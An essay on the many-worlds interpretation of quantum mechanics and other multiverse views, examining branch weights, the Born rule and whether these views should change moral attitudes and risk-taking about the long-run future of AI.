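# Whether many-worlds and multiverse views should change what we care about in the long-run future of AI

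## Branching worlds and the choices they bear on

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own part of reality. The American physicist Hugh Everett III proposed it in a dissertation published in 1957. Some cosmologists and philosophers have reached similar views for other reasons, holding that distant regions of space, or other possible worlds, contain the outcomes that never occur here. If any of these views is right, the long-run future of AI might go well in some parts of reality and end in catastrophe in others, and both outcomes would be equally real. Philosophers and people who worry about AI disagree about whether that should change what we value, how much risk we accept, or how we feel about the prospect.

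### One measurement with two outcomes

Physicists describe a system such as an electron by its quantum state, also called its wavefunction. Electrons have a property called spin, and a detector that measures spin along a given axis always returns one of two results, "up" or "down". Before the measurement, though, the electron can be in a superposition, a state that is a sum of the two:

state = √0.7 × (up) + √0.3 × (down)

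The numbers in front, about 0.84 and 0.55, are amplitudes. Their squares are 0.7 and 0.3.

The up and down parts of an electron's superposition can reinforce or cancel each other, as waves do, and experiments show the results. This interference is a problem for the view that the electron is really up or really down and the formula only records our ignorance. According to Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in their survey of the field, *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, treating the parts as mere probabilities at this stage gives the wrong predictions.

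Now a detector measures the electron. The Schrödinger equation, the law for how quantum states change over time, has an awkward consequence here. A detector that would read "up" for an up electron, and "down" for a down electron, goes into a superposition of its own when it meets a superposed one:

√0.7 × (electron up, detector reads "up") + √0.3 × (electron down, detector reads "down")

A physicist who looks at the detector becomes part of the sum in the same way. Yet nobody has ever seen a detector show both results. The traditional remedy adds a second law, collapse, under which measurement keeps one term at random and deletes the rest. Everett kept the Schrödinger equation and left out collapse. In his account, both terms remain, and each contains a physicist who sees one definite result.

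Decoherence separates the two physicists. Air molecules and particles of light constantly bounce off the detector in ways that depend on its reading, so the surroundings soon differ between the two terms as well. To make the terms interfere again, someone would have to undo the differences in all those particles, which is far beyond any technology. Franklin (2023), in *Incoherent?*, compares the result to a bouncing ball. The height of one bounce is enough to predict the next, and the arrangement of the ball's molecules adds almost nothing. Likewise, after decoherence, the state of one term is enough to predict what happens there, and the other term makes practically no difference. Each term is now a branch, a part of the quantum state that behaves like a separate and roughly classical world.

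On this account, branches are real but a little fuzzy, with no exact moment when the world splits and no exact number of branches afterwards. Any outcome with a nonzero amplitude, however tiny, occurs in some branch, but not everything imaginable happens, because some outcomes have an amplitude of zero.

### Weight, probability and expected value

The weight of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude, so the "up" branch has weight 0.7 and the "down" branch 0.3. The weights of all branches sum to 1. If the "up" branch splits again, the weights of the new branches sum to 0.7.

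The physicist Lev Vaidman calls this quantity a world's "measure of existence" in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002). Despite the name, Vaidman is explicit that nobody feels it. Lamps look as bright and objects feel as heavy, he says, to a person in a branch of tiny weight as to someone in a branch of large weight.

The Born rule connects weights to experimental results by setting the probability of each outcome equal to its squared amplitude, here 70% for "up" and 30% for "down". Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, point out that experiments have confirmed predictions that rely on the rule to up to 13 decimal places.

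Suppose the physicist measures 1,000 such electrons in a row. If every outcome happens, every sequence of ups and downs occurs in some branch, including the one with 1,000 downs, whose weight is 0.3¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻⁵²³. The branches with between 650 and 750 ups hold more than 99.9% of the weight, and laboratories get results of this sort. Branch counting, the policy of treating branches equally whatever their weight, makes the wrong predictions because most of the possible sequences contain about 500 ups. It is also poorly defined, since there is no exact number of branches to count. Adlam and Barandes, who reject many-worlds, agree with its defenders on this point.

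But if both results are certain to occur, what is the 70% a probability of? Vaidman answers by imagining that the experimenter takes a sleeping pill before the measurement, and assistants carry him to room A or room B depending on the result. When he wakes with his eyes shut, he is in a particular room but does not know which, so he can sensibly ask how likely each one is. Vaidman then adds a postulate that the experimenter should match his confidence to the weights, and does not claim to derive the number.

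The experimenter's confidence is a credence, or degree of belief. Credences need not have anything to do with branching. Someone who has never looked up the trillionth digit of pi might have a credence of 0.5 that it is even, but the digit is the same in every branch. Likewise, a forecaster's 10% credence in an AI catastrophe does not imply that catastrophe occurs in branches with a tenth of the total weight.

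Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability or branch weight. A bet that pays $100 on "up" and nothing on "down" has an expected value of 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $0 = $70. In a single world, $70 is the average return on many such bets. On many-worlds, it is also a weighted sum of payoffs that all occur, and it has long been disputed whether that sum should guide choice the way an ordinary expectation does.

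Credence and weight can differ within one decision. For example, there might be two plans for making a dangerous technology safe, exactly one of which works. The same plan works in every branch, but nobody can tell which one it is.

- If people simply pick a plan, they should have a credence of 0.5 that every branch following that choice survives and 0.5 that none does.
- If they let an evenly weighted quantum measurement pick, branches with half the weight survive and branches with the other half do not, for certain.

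The expected share of surviving weight is 0.5 either way, so expected value gives no reason to prefer either procedure. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, describes trades like this, in which people exchange uncertainty about whether things go well or badly for near-certainty of a mixture.

### Three kinds of multiverse

Quantum branches share a single past until they split, and they all follow the same physical laws. People also use the word "multiverse" for two other things.

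One is more ordinary space. Telescopes can see only as far as light has had time to travel since the Big Bang, and space may go on far beyond that, perhaps forever. If the hypothesis of eternal inflation is right, the very rapid expansion of the early universe stopped in our neighbourhood but continues elsewhere, endlessly producing new regions. In an infinite space with enough variety in its starting conditions, anything that has some chance of happening in a region happens in at least one. There would be near-copies of Earth whose history with AI goes differently from ours. None of this depends on Everett's many-worlds view, which could be true or false whatever the size of the universe.

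The other comes from philosophy. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), David Lewis argued for modal realism, the view that every possible world is as real as ours. He based his case on the view's ability to make sense of talk about what could have been, rather than on physical evidence. On his account, saying that a war might have gone the other way means that in some other world a very similar war did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis's worlds far outnumber the quantum branches, since they include worlds with every possible physics. Quantum mechanics supplies a natural measure for weighting branches, whereas cosmologists still argue about how to compare the sizes of infinite collections of regions, and modal realism has no such measure for its worlds.

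The three differ again in what an action can affect. A branch has one past and many futures, so what a person does now can shape the branches that descend from hers, including how much of their weight goes to good outcomes and how much to bad. She can do nothing for branches that have already split off. Sufficiently distant regions of space are out of reach too, because no signal outruns light and the expansion of the universe carries those regions away faster than a signal could close the gap. Lewis's worlds stand in no spatial or causal relation to ours whatever. (Some decision theorists think that a choice can matter even where it has no influence, if similar agents elsewhere are reasoning in the same way. That is a claim about rational choice, and it requires no signal between worlds.)

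### How contested many-worlds is

Physicists disagree about whether branches exist. For the centenary of quantum mechanics, *Nature* surveyed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved the theory, along with attendees of an anniversary meeting, about which interpretation they thought best. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports the 1,101 responses. The most popular answers appear below, with what each implies for the "down" result when the physicist sees "up".

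| Interpretation | Share | What becomes of "down" |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | It does not happen; measurement yields a single result |
| Epistemic | 17% | Nothing real disappears, because the quantum state only encoded information |
| Many-worlds | 15% | It happens in another branch |
| Bohmian mechanics | 7% | It does not happen; particles always had definite positions, with a wave guiding them |
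| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | A physical process removes it, with no need for an observer |
| Relational | 4% | Results hold only relative to a particular system |

These figures are uncertain because about 7% of those contacted replied, and people with strong views on the subject may well have been more likely to reply. The survey also offered many-worlds and "consistent histories" as a single option. *Nature* later corrected this as a mistake, since consistent histories does not involve branching into different worlds. The error probably made little difference, because only three respondents wrote in that they preferred consistent histories, and none of them had ticked the combined option.

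Low confidence seems to me the more telling result.

Only 24% of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and the others regarded it as adequate or merely useful. Asked about the wavefunction, 47% called it a mathematical tool and 36% a partial or complete representation of physical reality. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of the same article, includes a question about an unobserved electron facing a screen with two slits. About 31% thought that the electron goes through both slits, 14% that it does not, and 48% that the question is meaningless.

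Many-worlds has more support among people who want a theory to describe what exists as well as make predictions. Blackshaw and Franklin describe it as the most popular of the realist interpretations by a significant margin. Its main attraction is simplicity. It needs no collapse law, and its defenders argue that it also avoids any instantaneous influence between distant particles. However, it implies a vast number of worlds that nobody can visit.

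Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter soon. A decisive test would have to make a macroscopic object interfere with itself across branches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a superposition of a vibrating device with 10¹⁶ atoms, which is only borderline macroscopic.

The objection that bears most on ethics concerns probability. Adlam and Barandes ask the reader to picture a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. The fraction of red marbles is 43%, but there is no 43% *probability* until somebody draws a marble, and on many-worlds nobody draws. They argue that its defenders cannot get the Born rule by any route:

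- They cannot put it among the basic laws, because those laws do not mention branches.
- They cannot deduce it from the laws, because premises without probability in them do not yield conclusions about probability.
- They cannot infer it from past experiments, because almost any pattern of results occurs in some branch.

Vaidman would dispute the first step. He offers his postulate as part of the link between the physics and our experience, not as a law about the quantum state. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a theory may simply assume such a link.

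### Four attitudes to the future of AI

People who assume that the branches are real have drawn four different attitudes to AI from that assumption. The first is indifference, on the ground that every outcome happens anyway, so no choice about AI makes any difference to the whole. The second is comfort in the thought that humanity survives in some branches, however badly AI goes in most. The third is greater caution, reasoning that a small risk of an AI catastrophe is no longer something everyone might escape, because real people suffer it in some branches. The fourth is concern for one policy over all branches, which means acting in each situation by the rule that would be best for the branches taken together.

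## Whether choices matter if every possibility is real

The best-known argument for indifference concerns Lewis's possible worlds rather than quantum branches. On Lewis's view, the word "actual" works like "here": it picks out the speaker's own world without giving that world any special standing. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Adams objected by asking what could be wrong with bringing about an evil if it will occur in some other world anyway. He doubted that Lewis could give an ethically satisfying answer. Cresswell notes in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005) that Adams spent little more than a paragraph on the argument. Mark Heller devoted a whole paper to it, *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003).

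Lewis holds that nobody lives in two worlds. If you save a drowning child and someone very like you in another world lets a similar child drown, that person is your counterpart rather than you.

1. If modal realism is true, everything that could happen does happen in some world.
2. So the total of good and evil across all worlds is the same whatever anyone does.
3. An act matters morally only if it changes that total.
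4. So if modal realism is true, it does not matter morally what anyone does.
5. But it does matter whether someone saves a drowning child.
6. So modal realism is false.

Adams raises the worry in step 4. Heller goes all the way to step 6.

Heller supports the argument with a story set in a single world. A child named Righty is drowning on Earth, and only Roz can save him. On a distant planet, a child named Lefty is drowning, and only Lisa can save him. Roz and Lisa are in identical brain states, and each woman's choice starts with one electron in her brain. Spin up leads her to rescue the child, and spin down leads her to walk by. The laws of nature ensure that the two electrons always have opposite spins, so exactly one child will drown whatever Roz chooses. Heller thinks that Roz may have no clear duty to save Righty, and that modal realism would put every rescuer in her position.

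### Lewis and the impartial agent

Lewis accepted that the total never changes, but rejected step 3. He says that when a person wants to live, she wants to live herself, not for somebody in some world to live. Cresswell compares her to someone with a lottery ticket, who is not consoled by knowing that somebody will win.

Lewis, as quoted in Pruss's *Possible Worlds* (2001), thought that moral aims are self-regarding in a similar way. On his view, anyone who does evil becomes a causal source of evil, and a virtuous person does not want to be one. The evils of other worlds "aren't your evils". He conceded a problem only for especially pure utilitarians, who want to maximise the total good regardless of where it falls and who enjoys it.

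The philosopher Richard Gale suggested that if every possibility is real, I could present committing a murder as a noble sacrifice of my own virtue to protect that of my counterpart, who refrains. Pruss rejects modal realism but defends Lewis against this objection with a story that involves only one world. A tyrant orders a prisoner to kill another prisoner. If he refuses, the tyrant will execute him and give the same order to each of 999 others in turn until someone obeys. Somebody will almost certainly do the killing, but many people think the first prisoner should still refuse. They already believe that morality is about what each person does, not the total number of murderers.

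Lewis's reply works less well for someone who only wants fewer people to die. Pruss imagines that I can free Smith, a stranger whom a dictator is about to execute, by sending a two-word e-mail. For simplicity, he supposes that this is the only free choice in my world's history, so that just one other world matches mine up to that point. If I send the e-mail, the Smith in my world lives and the Smith in the other world dies. If I don't, the reverse happens, so one Smith dies either way. Both are strangers to me and equally real, so it is unclear why it should matter that one of them shares my space and time.

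Lewis might say that I cause only the rescue in my own world. Pruss doubts that Lewis can say this, because Lewis analysed causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, and by that test my laziness also "causes" a rescue in another world. Even a better theory of causation would only give me a reason to be the one who saves a life. Someone who cares about strangers for the strangers' own sake is usually happy for anyone to save them, and Pruss finds something selfish in insisting on doing it oneself.

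I think Pruss is right about this. Lewis has an answer for the many people whose ethics is about their own conduct, their friends and their neighbours, but he has little to offer an impartial agent. Much of the concern about human extinction is impartial in this sense.

Two other replies are meant to be stronger. Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, disputes step 2. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she expects you to take only that box, and nothing if she expects you to take both. Lewis, like most philosophers who write about the problem, would take both, because the choice can no longer affect what is in the closed box. Hill argues that you likewise can't affect what your counterpart does, so if you save a child, there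 is one more survivor than if you don't, whether or not your counterpart also saves one.

That would satisfy an impartial agent, but it requires a large theoretical commitment. If modal realism guarantees that one of you saves someone and the other does not, then "two survivors" and "no survivors" are impossible, and Hill needs impossible worlds to make sense of the comparison.

Cresswell thinks the argument rests on a misreading of modal realism. For Lewis, "my counterpart saves the child in another world" means no more than "I could have saved the child", and I am to blame for walking away because I could have saved her. If I had no such counterpart, I could not have saved her and would not be to blame. On this reading, counterparts are not extra people in far-off places like Lisa, so Heller's story is not about counterparts. Cresswell admits that Lewis may have trouble explaining how another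 world differs from a disconnected part of this one.

### Changing the weights

Cresswell's defence does not help someone who believes in quantum branches, because branches are supposed to be part of the actual world. Cresswell grants that if disconnected parts of the actual world realised every possibility, the moral consequences would follow.

We also can't use the drowning child to refute many-worlds the way Heller uses her against Lewis. The philosopher Alex Barber holds that moral opinion, however profound, isn't evidence about empirical matters, and whether the quantum state collapses is an empirical matter. So if steps 1 to 4 held for branches, we would have to accept the conclusion.

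Fortunately, step 2 fails for branches. All the possible outcomes still occur, but their weights can depend on what people do.

Qureshi-Hurst (2023), in *The Many Worries of Many Worlds*, explains branching with Schrödinger's cat. The cat is in a closed box with a vial of poison, which breaks if a radioactive decay occurs within the hour. The probability of decay is 0.5, so after the hour the cat is alive in half the weight and dead in the other half. Now give the cat a keeper, who cannot call off the experiment but can choose the radioactive sample. A sample about a third of the size brings the probability of decay down to 0.2. If we score a live cat as 100 and a dead one as 0, her options look like this:

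| Sample | Weight where the cat lives | Weight where it dies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Small | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80 |

Some branches have a live cat and some have a dead one whichever sample she picks. If we only list what happens somewhere, her choice makes no difference. If we also ask how much weight each outcome has, her care moves 0.3 of the weight from death to survival. Lewis's worlds have no weights for her to move. (Whether she should care about weight is a separate question.)

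One could object that the keeper picks the large sample in some branches anyway. She probably does, but the two choices need not have equal weight, and their weights may depend on how she thinks about the decision. Qureshi-Hurst repeats the philosopher David Wallace's list of processes that cause branching: quantum experiments, natural events such as radiation mutating a cell, and chaotic processes that magnify tiny differences. Decisions are not on the list, so a decision divides the world only if a process of this kind tips it different ways in different branches.

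Say that the keeper thinks hard about the cat and, as a result, picks the small sample in 0.9 of the weight. The cat then lives in

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

of the weight. A keeper who hardly thinks at all might pick the small sample in only 0.2 of the weight, which gives

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56.

So even counting the branches where the keeper chooses badly, thinking hard adds 0.21 to the weight of the branches where the cat lives. Heller's story rules out this kind of improvement, because every rescue by Roz comes with a failure by Lisa. Nothing in quantum mechanics makes one keeper careless because another was careful. If the keeper's choice depended on a single electron with evenly weighted spins, the branches where the cat lives would have a weight of 0.65 regardless, and Heller would have a point, but the choice would then be random rather than a decision.

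### Determinism

In a 2021 blog post, Pruss extends the charge of indifference to quantum branching. He writes that total reality is the same whatever we do, so preventing an evil only changes which branch we are in. If he means that the same outcomes occur with the same weights whatever we choose, the keeper is a counterexample.

The remark can also be read as a point about determinism. The Schrödinger equation is deterministic, so the state of the universe at one time settles its state at every later time, including the weights of the branches. The keeper's careful thought and the figure of 0.77 were already settled before she was born. In that sense, nobody inside the universe can change the distribution of branches.

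But this is the old problem of free will, and it would be just as pressing in a single world that ran on Newton's laws. Determinism does not imply fatalism, the view that the result will be the same whatever you choose. The cat does well in branches that carry most of the weight because the keeper thinks carefully, and it would have done worse if she had thought less carefully. Those who hold that free will is compatible with determinism need no further answer.

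Pruss cannot, since he describes himself as an incompatibilist, someone who thinks that free choices and determinism exclude each other. Incompatibilists have a reason to dislike many-worlds, because it is deterministic, but they have the same reason to dislike Bohmian mechanics, which is also deterministic and contains only one world.

### Duties and failed intentions

Pruss also believes that branching may damage agent-centred duties. These are duties about what a person herself does, such as not lying or not killing, and they were what Lewis fell back on. Pruss considers someone who is deciding whether to comfort or insult a suffering person, and he describes three theories of what becomes of her when the world branches:

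- She goes into all the branches, with a split consciousness. Then there will be branches where she acts well and branches where she acts badly, no matter what.
- The people in the new branches are new people. Then she neither comforts nor insults anyone; one descendant of hers does the first and another does the second.
- Infinitely many minds inhabit her body, and infinitely many go into each branch. Her own mind enters just one, so there is something that she herself does, provided she can somehow control which branch she enters.

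Only the last theory leaves clear room for agent-centred duties, and Pruss notes that it is not the most prominent.

Under the theory of split consciousness, Lewis can no longer say that the wrongdoer in the other world is somebody else, which was part of his defence. Pruss had already argued in his dissertation that this defence fails if one person can exist in several worlds, since my refraining from murder here would then mean that I commit it there.

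With branches, however, good conduct in one does not cause bad conduct in another. Suppose a person's character and reasons lead her to comfort the sufferer in branches with 0.999 of the weight. She is cruel in the remaining 0.001, and does wrong only there, but her kindness elsewhere does not cause that cruelty. Similarly, a parent who resolves to be patient with her children knows that she will certainly lose her temper now and then over twenty years, but this does not release her from trying.

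The theory of new people seems to me to have implausible consequences. If radiation and chaos split the world all the time, it implies that nobody lasts long enough to finish a sentence, keep a promise or deserve punishment for a past crime. Money saved for one's own old age would go to someone else. Qureshi-Hurst points out how much of ordinary life depends on people persisting through time. It is more reasonable to conclude, as Derek Parfit did when he considered imaginary cases in which one person divides into two, that what matters is something other than strict identity.

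Branching does, however, change what an intention can achieve. The keeper intends the cat to live, but she knows for certain that it will die in some branches. In a single world, she could hope that it would simply live. Under many-worlds, almost any intention about the outside world fails somewhere, if only in branches of tiny weight. She can still intend to give the bad branches as little weight as possible, and whether she succeeds depends on what she does. But someone who aims to prevent a catastrophe in every branch cannot succeed if every option leaves the catastrophe some weight.

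### Branches that vanish

Other branching theories have quite different consequences. *Morality in a branching universe* (Miller, 2006) examines the philosopher Storrs McCall's model, in which the past is a single trunk and every physically possible future already exists as a branch. As time passes, one branch joins the trunk and the rest vanish.

Miller imagines Molly, who is deciding whether to conceive a child. On McCall's model, her possible children all exist already on future branches, and they cease to exist if she decides against conceiving. Miller argues that if it is wrong to let a person cease to exist, Molly has a duty to procreate. One might object that these children don't yet have plans to frustrate or friends to grieve for them. Miller replies that it still seems wrong to press a button that would erase another universe, including its past, even though its inhabitants would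 then never have had any plans.

Readers can treat the result as a reason to reject McCall's model or to revise their moral views, and Miller does not choose between the two. The result does not apply to Everett's branches, because those do not vanish, so Molly does not erase anyone who already exists if she remains childless.

### One corner of reality

Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, believes in many-worlds. In his essay "Living in Many Worlds", he compares the terrible branches we cannot affect to the twelfth century, whose horrors are not our responsibility because they are over. He suggests counting every world that is not in your future as part of a "generalized past". He says you should live in your own world and make the same decisions you would have made before you heard of quantum physics.

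In 2019, one effective altruist called the many-worlds view a little deflating. If it is true, he thought, we are only working to save our corner of reality, which seemed to him at odds with Yudkowsky's calls to save the world. He also worried that altruism turns into a kind of self-interest, a wish to be in the corner where good things happen.

I think the worry about self-interest is mistaken. When the keeper picks the small sample, she wants the branches where the cat lives to have more total weight, and isn't trying to get herself into one of them. She could want this just as much if she were about to leave the building and never learn the result.

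Our choices can affect only a small part of the whole quantum state. Suppose our present branch has weight *w*, as a share of the whole. Then a choice that raises the weight of a good future from 0.5 to 0.8 of our branch raises it from 0.5*w* to 0.8*w* of the whole. After billions of years of branching, *w* must be extremely small, and so must the gain of 0.3*w*. But *w* multiplies every option open to us, so the better choice is still better by the same proportion. (Infinite totals of value would complicate the sum.) The part we can affect is also larger than it may sound, because it includes every branch that will ever split off from this one, and so everyone whom an act today could cause to live or die.

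## Branch weight as a guide to action

The cat's keeper can move weight from branches where the cat dies to branches where it lives, but it is not obvious why she should. Nobody feels the weight of a branch, and death is just as final in a low-weight branch as in a high-weight one. If both branches are equally real, they may seem to count equally.

In 1999, the physicist David Deutsch claimed to prove that a rational person who knew the world was about to branch must treat branch weights as if they were ordinary probabilities when deciding which bets to accept. David Wallace reworked the proof several times, ending with the version in his 2012 book, *The Emergent Multiverse*.

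Here, a person's probabilities are just those her preferences reveal, as in the standard theory of rational choice, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. If she would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, she treats rain as more probable. Deutsch applied this test to branches.

### Swapping the prize

The simplest version of the proof comes from Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he keeps online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it. An atom is about to enter a superposition of decayed and undecayed, with equal amplitudes. Alice can take one of two bets. Bet A pays her $1,000 if the atom decays, and bet B pays her $1,000 if it does not. She likes money and has no interest in atoms. The bets lead to these states:

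Bet A: √½ × (decayed, paid) + √½ × (undecayed, unpaid)

Bet B: √½ × (decayed, unpaid) + √½ × (undecayed, paid)

A millisecond after the payout, some process erases every trace of what the atom did and of which bet Alice took. Whichever bet she chose, the state is now

√½ × (paid) + √½ × (unpaid)

The argument then runs as follows.

1. With the erasure, both bets end in the same physical state. Alice can't spend the money within a millisecond, so only that final state matters to her, and she must be indifferent between the bets.
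2. The erasure itself does not bother her, whether or not she has won. So leaving it out makes neither bet better or worse.
3. So she is also indifferent between the bets without the erasure.
4. Someone who doesn't mind which of two branches carries the prize is treating the branches as equally probable. Alice therefore gives each a probability of ½.

This symmetry argument would not work for a coin toss in a single world. Only one of heads and tails happens, so something must break the apparent symmetry between them. On many-worlds, both results happen, so nothing has to break it.

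A perfect erasure is probably impossible. Wallace suspects that the information would scatter irrecoverably into the surroundings, leaving the two final states different in microscopic detail. He replies that Alice does not care which arrangement of scattered particles she ends up with.

### Splitting the heavier branch

Now suppose that the decay branch has weight ⅔ and the other has ⅓. Swapping the prize no longer leads to the same state, because Alice gets the money in the branch with weight ⅔ under bet A and in the branch with weight ⅓ under bet B. She can prefer bet A, but the swap alone does not determine by how much.

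To find out, the laboratory adds a step. In the decay branch, and only there, it measures an electron whose "up" and "down" parts have equal amplitudes. Nothing that Alice cares about depends on the result. There are now three branches:

- decayed, electron up: weight ⅓
- decayed, electron down: weight ⅓
- undecayed: weight ⅓

Since these weights are equal, the swapping argument applies to any two branches, and Alice must give each a probability of ⅓. Bet A pays in two of them, so she gives decay a probability of ⅔. The electron made no difference to her, so she must give decay the same probability when nobody measures the electron. If every extra dollar is worth the same to her, she should pay up to about $667 for bet A.

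The method works for any weights that are fractions. If they are *m/n* and (*n − m*)/*n*, the laboratory splits the first branch into *m* equal parts and the second into *n − m*, which gives

value of the bet = [*m* × (value of first prize) + (*n − m*) × (value of second prize)] / *n*

The last steps of the proof can cover the remaining cases because fractions can come as close as we like to any other number. The formula is just expected value, with branch weights as the probabilities.

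The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, points out that Deutsch and Wallace's result constrains rational people more than Savage's theory does. Under Savage's theory, two rational people with the same evidence can disagree about the probability of rain, but Deutsch and Wallace don't allow them to disagree in this way about a quantum measurement whose weights they know. People may still value the prizes however they like.

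### What the axioms rule out

The proof needs assumptions about what a rational person may care about. Deutsch's original version relied on an unstated one, which Wallace later named measurement neutrality. It is the assumption that a rational person does not mind how a laboratory carries out a measurement, as long as the system, its state, the measured quantity and the payoffs stay the same. This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because two ways of measuring the same atom can divide the world differently, as with the extra electron.

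Wallace's later versions use narrower axioms. The table gives the most important assumptions from across the different versions.

| Axiom | What it requires | Who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Prefer a bet that adds a prize in some branch and changes nothing else | Someone who prefers physics to music but would rather be a musician in a few branches, for variety |
| Physicality | Have the same attitude to the same physical process, however anyone describes it | Someone whose bets depend on whether the laboratory labels the results 1 and 2 or 5 and 9 |
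| Branching indifference | Do not mind a split that brings nobody a reward or a punishment | Someone who wants as many successors as possible |
| Diachronic consistency | If your later self in every branch would prefer one way of continuing to another, prefer it now as well | Someone who makes plans that her later selves will want to undo |

Step 2 of the swapping argument uses diachronic consistency to infer that the present Alice must be indifferent to the erasure, because each later Alice is. The electron step uses branching indifference.

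The philosopher David Albert jokingly suggested multiplying each branch's weight by your body mass, since there is more of you in the branches where you are fat. This rule violates diachronic consistency. Suppose Alice weighs 80 kilograms and faces two branches of equal branch weight, and she wins a prize in one of them. If her winning self grows to 120 kilograms, the winning branch's share rises from ½ to 120/(120 + 80) = 0.6. So today's Alice wants the winner to overeat, though the winner will see no point in it. Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, quotes Wallace's reply that such a person would have a motive to hire "minders" to force diets on her later selves. Because the world branches constantly, these conflicts would multiply until she could not carry out any plan.

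Branching indifference is harder to defend, because wanting more successors is not obviously mad. Wallace's first defence is that the wish is impractical, since someone who held it would have to track every radioactive decay around her and estimate how much branching each option would cause over the whole future of the universe. He compares her to a man who says he would like to date someone with a prime number of atoms in her body. Nothing the man does could bring him closer to this, so it is doubtful that he really wants it.

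Mallah answers that what we can keep track of doesn't affect how much a branch matters. He adds that if we know too little to count branches, we have no better reason to go by their weights. That seems right, but Wallace has a better argument against counting, which is that there is no such thing as the number of branches.

### Why nobody can count branches

Egalitarianism, as Greaves calls it, is the view that Alice should care equally about each of her successors because all are equally real. Wallace shows that this view faces problems even in an imaginary world where branches are perfectly distinct and have no weights.

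Every coin toss here splits the world in two. Someone tosses a coin, then tosses a second one only in the heads branch, which makes three branches: heads-heads, heads-tails and tails. Before the first toss, the swapping argument gives the heads side ½ of Alice's concern, because that toss creates two branches. A later toss that brings her nothing should not change that. But a machine could produce the same three branches in a single split, and the argument would then give each branch ⅓ and the heads side ⅔. Once the records are gone, nothing distinguishes the two versions, so Alice must value a bet on heads the same in both. She can't do that if heads counts for ½ in one and ⅔ in the other.

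An egalitarian might say that only the final count matters. But branching never stops, so there is no final count.

Weights remove the contradiction. Two even tosses, with the second made only after heads, give the tails branch a weight of ½ and the two heads branches ¼ each, whereas an even three-way split gives each branch ⅓. These are different physical states, and erasure cannot turn one into the other.

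Greaves gives several reasons why real quantum branches have no exact number. Decoherence picks out the branches only approximately, and the physics doesn't determine how finely to divide the quantum state. A slightly different division can change the number of branches enormously while leaving the total weight of each outcome about the same. Many of the quantities involved, such as position, also vary continuously, so the splitting is continuous too. An egalitarian would therefore care about a number that depends on how we choose to describe the world.

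Most other rules that ignore the Born rule have the same defect. For example, if we squared the weights before using them, a branch of weight ½ would score ¼. If we described the same branch more finely, as two branches of weight ¼, each would score 1/16, for a total of only ⅛.

Mallah accepts that decoherence does not supply a definite number of branches, but he denies that this establishes the Born rule by default. He suggests that probability may need something countable, and that many-worlds may therefore have no probabilities. He would prefer to count conscious observers by counting the computations that physical systems carry out. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do this count or whether it would agree with the Born rule. If it did not, he would conclude that the standard form of many-worlds is false. The argument by elimination therefore strongly favors branch weight over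 the known alternatives, but does not prove that weight is the right guide.

### Uncertainty and the caring measure

Alice knows that the atom will both decay and not decay. What does it mean for her to give decay a probability of ⅔?

Wallace and Simon Saunders say that an observer about to split is uncertain which result she will see. Saunders argues that she should not expect oblivion, because two people will remember being her. She also cannot expect to have both experiences together, because nobody will see both results at once. She can therefore only expect one of the results, without knowing which.

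Greaves thinks this is a mistake, because Alice can be uncertain only if there is some fact she doesn't know, and here there is none. She knows that one successor will see a decay and another won't, and that both are related to her in the way people are normally related to their later selves. Asking which of them she will *really* be is like asking for the exact location of an electron that doesn't have one. She should be certain that she will see the decay and also certain that she will see no decay, though she will never see both at once.

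Vaidman's experimenter, who wakes up in one of two rooms, is truly uncertain which room he is in, but only after the split. One could still argue that this later uncertainty should guide bets made before the split. If Alice knows how she will want to bet when she wakes, and won't learn anything relevant before then, she should bet that way now. Greaves accepts this argument but finds it a roundabout explanation, because Alice cares about what will happen to her successors, and their brief confusion on waking is irrelevant to that.

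Greaves instead proposes a caring measure, in which the weight of a branch is how much Alice should care about it. She follows Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is having a future person psychologically and causally connected to you in the right way. If that is why anyone cares about her own future, Alice has the same reason to care about every successor. She should use the weights to balance their interests when they conflict.

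Greaves's example is a form that Alice can sign before an electron measurement. If she signs, her spin-down successor gets chocolate and her spin-up successor has to eat olives, which she hates. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Score the chocolate as 10 and the olives as −10. With equal weights, signing comes to 0 and she can do as she likes. If spin down has weight 0.7, signing comes to

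0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

and she should sign. Saunders could say that she signs because she will probably get chocolate. According to Greaves, she knows perfectly well that she is condemning one successor to olives, and does it because she cares more about the other.

Both readings lead to the same actions, but the axioms are better supported on one than on the other. If Alice is only uncertain which result she will see, branching indifference is easy to accept, because an extra split does not make her any less sure of getting a guaranteed prize. But if all her successors will exist and she cares about each of them, she might well care how many there are. Greaves therefore does not think the proof can compel anyone who doubts its conclusion. She treats caring about successors in proportion to branch weight as more or less a basic principle of rationality, with some support from the lack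 of any sensible alternative.

Greaves compares this with ordinary self-interest to make it less alarming. Alice should care about the woman who will wake up in her bed tomorrow because that woman will have her memories and be continuous with her. Alice has no deeper reason why continuity should matter, but most of us would still think her irrational if she stopped caring. Greaves also says that people in low-weight branches are fully real, but that there is "less of" them.

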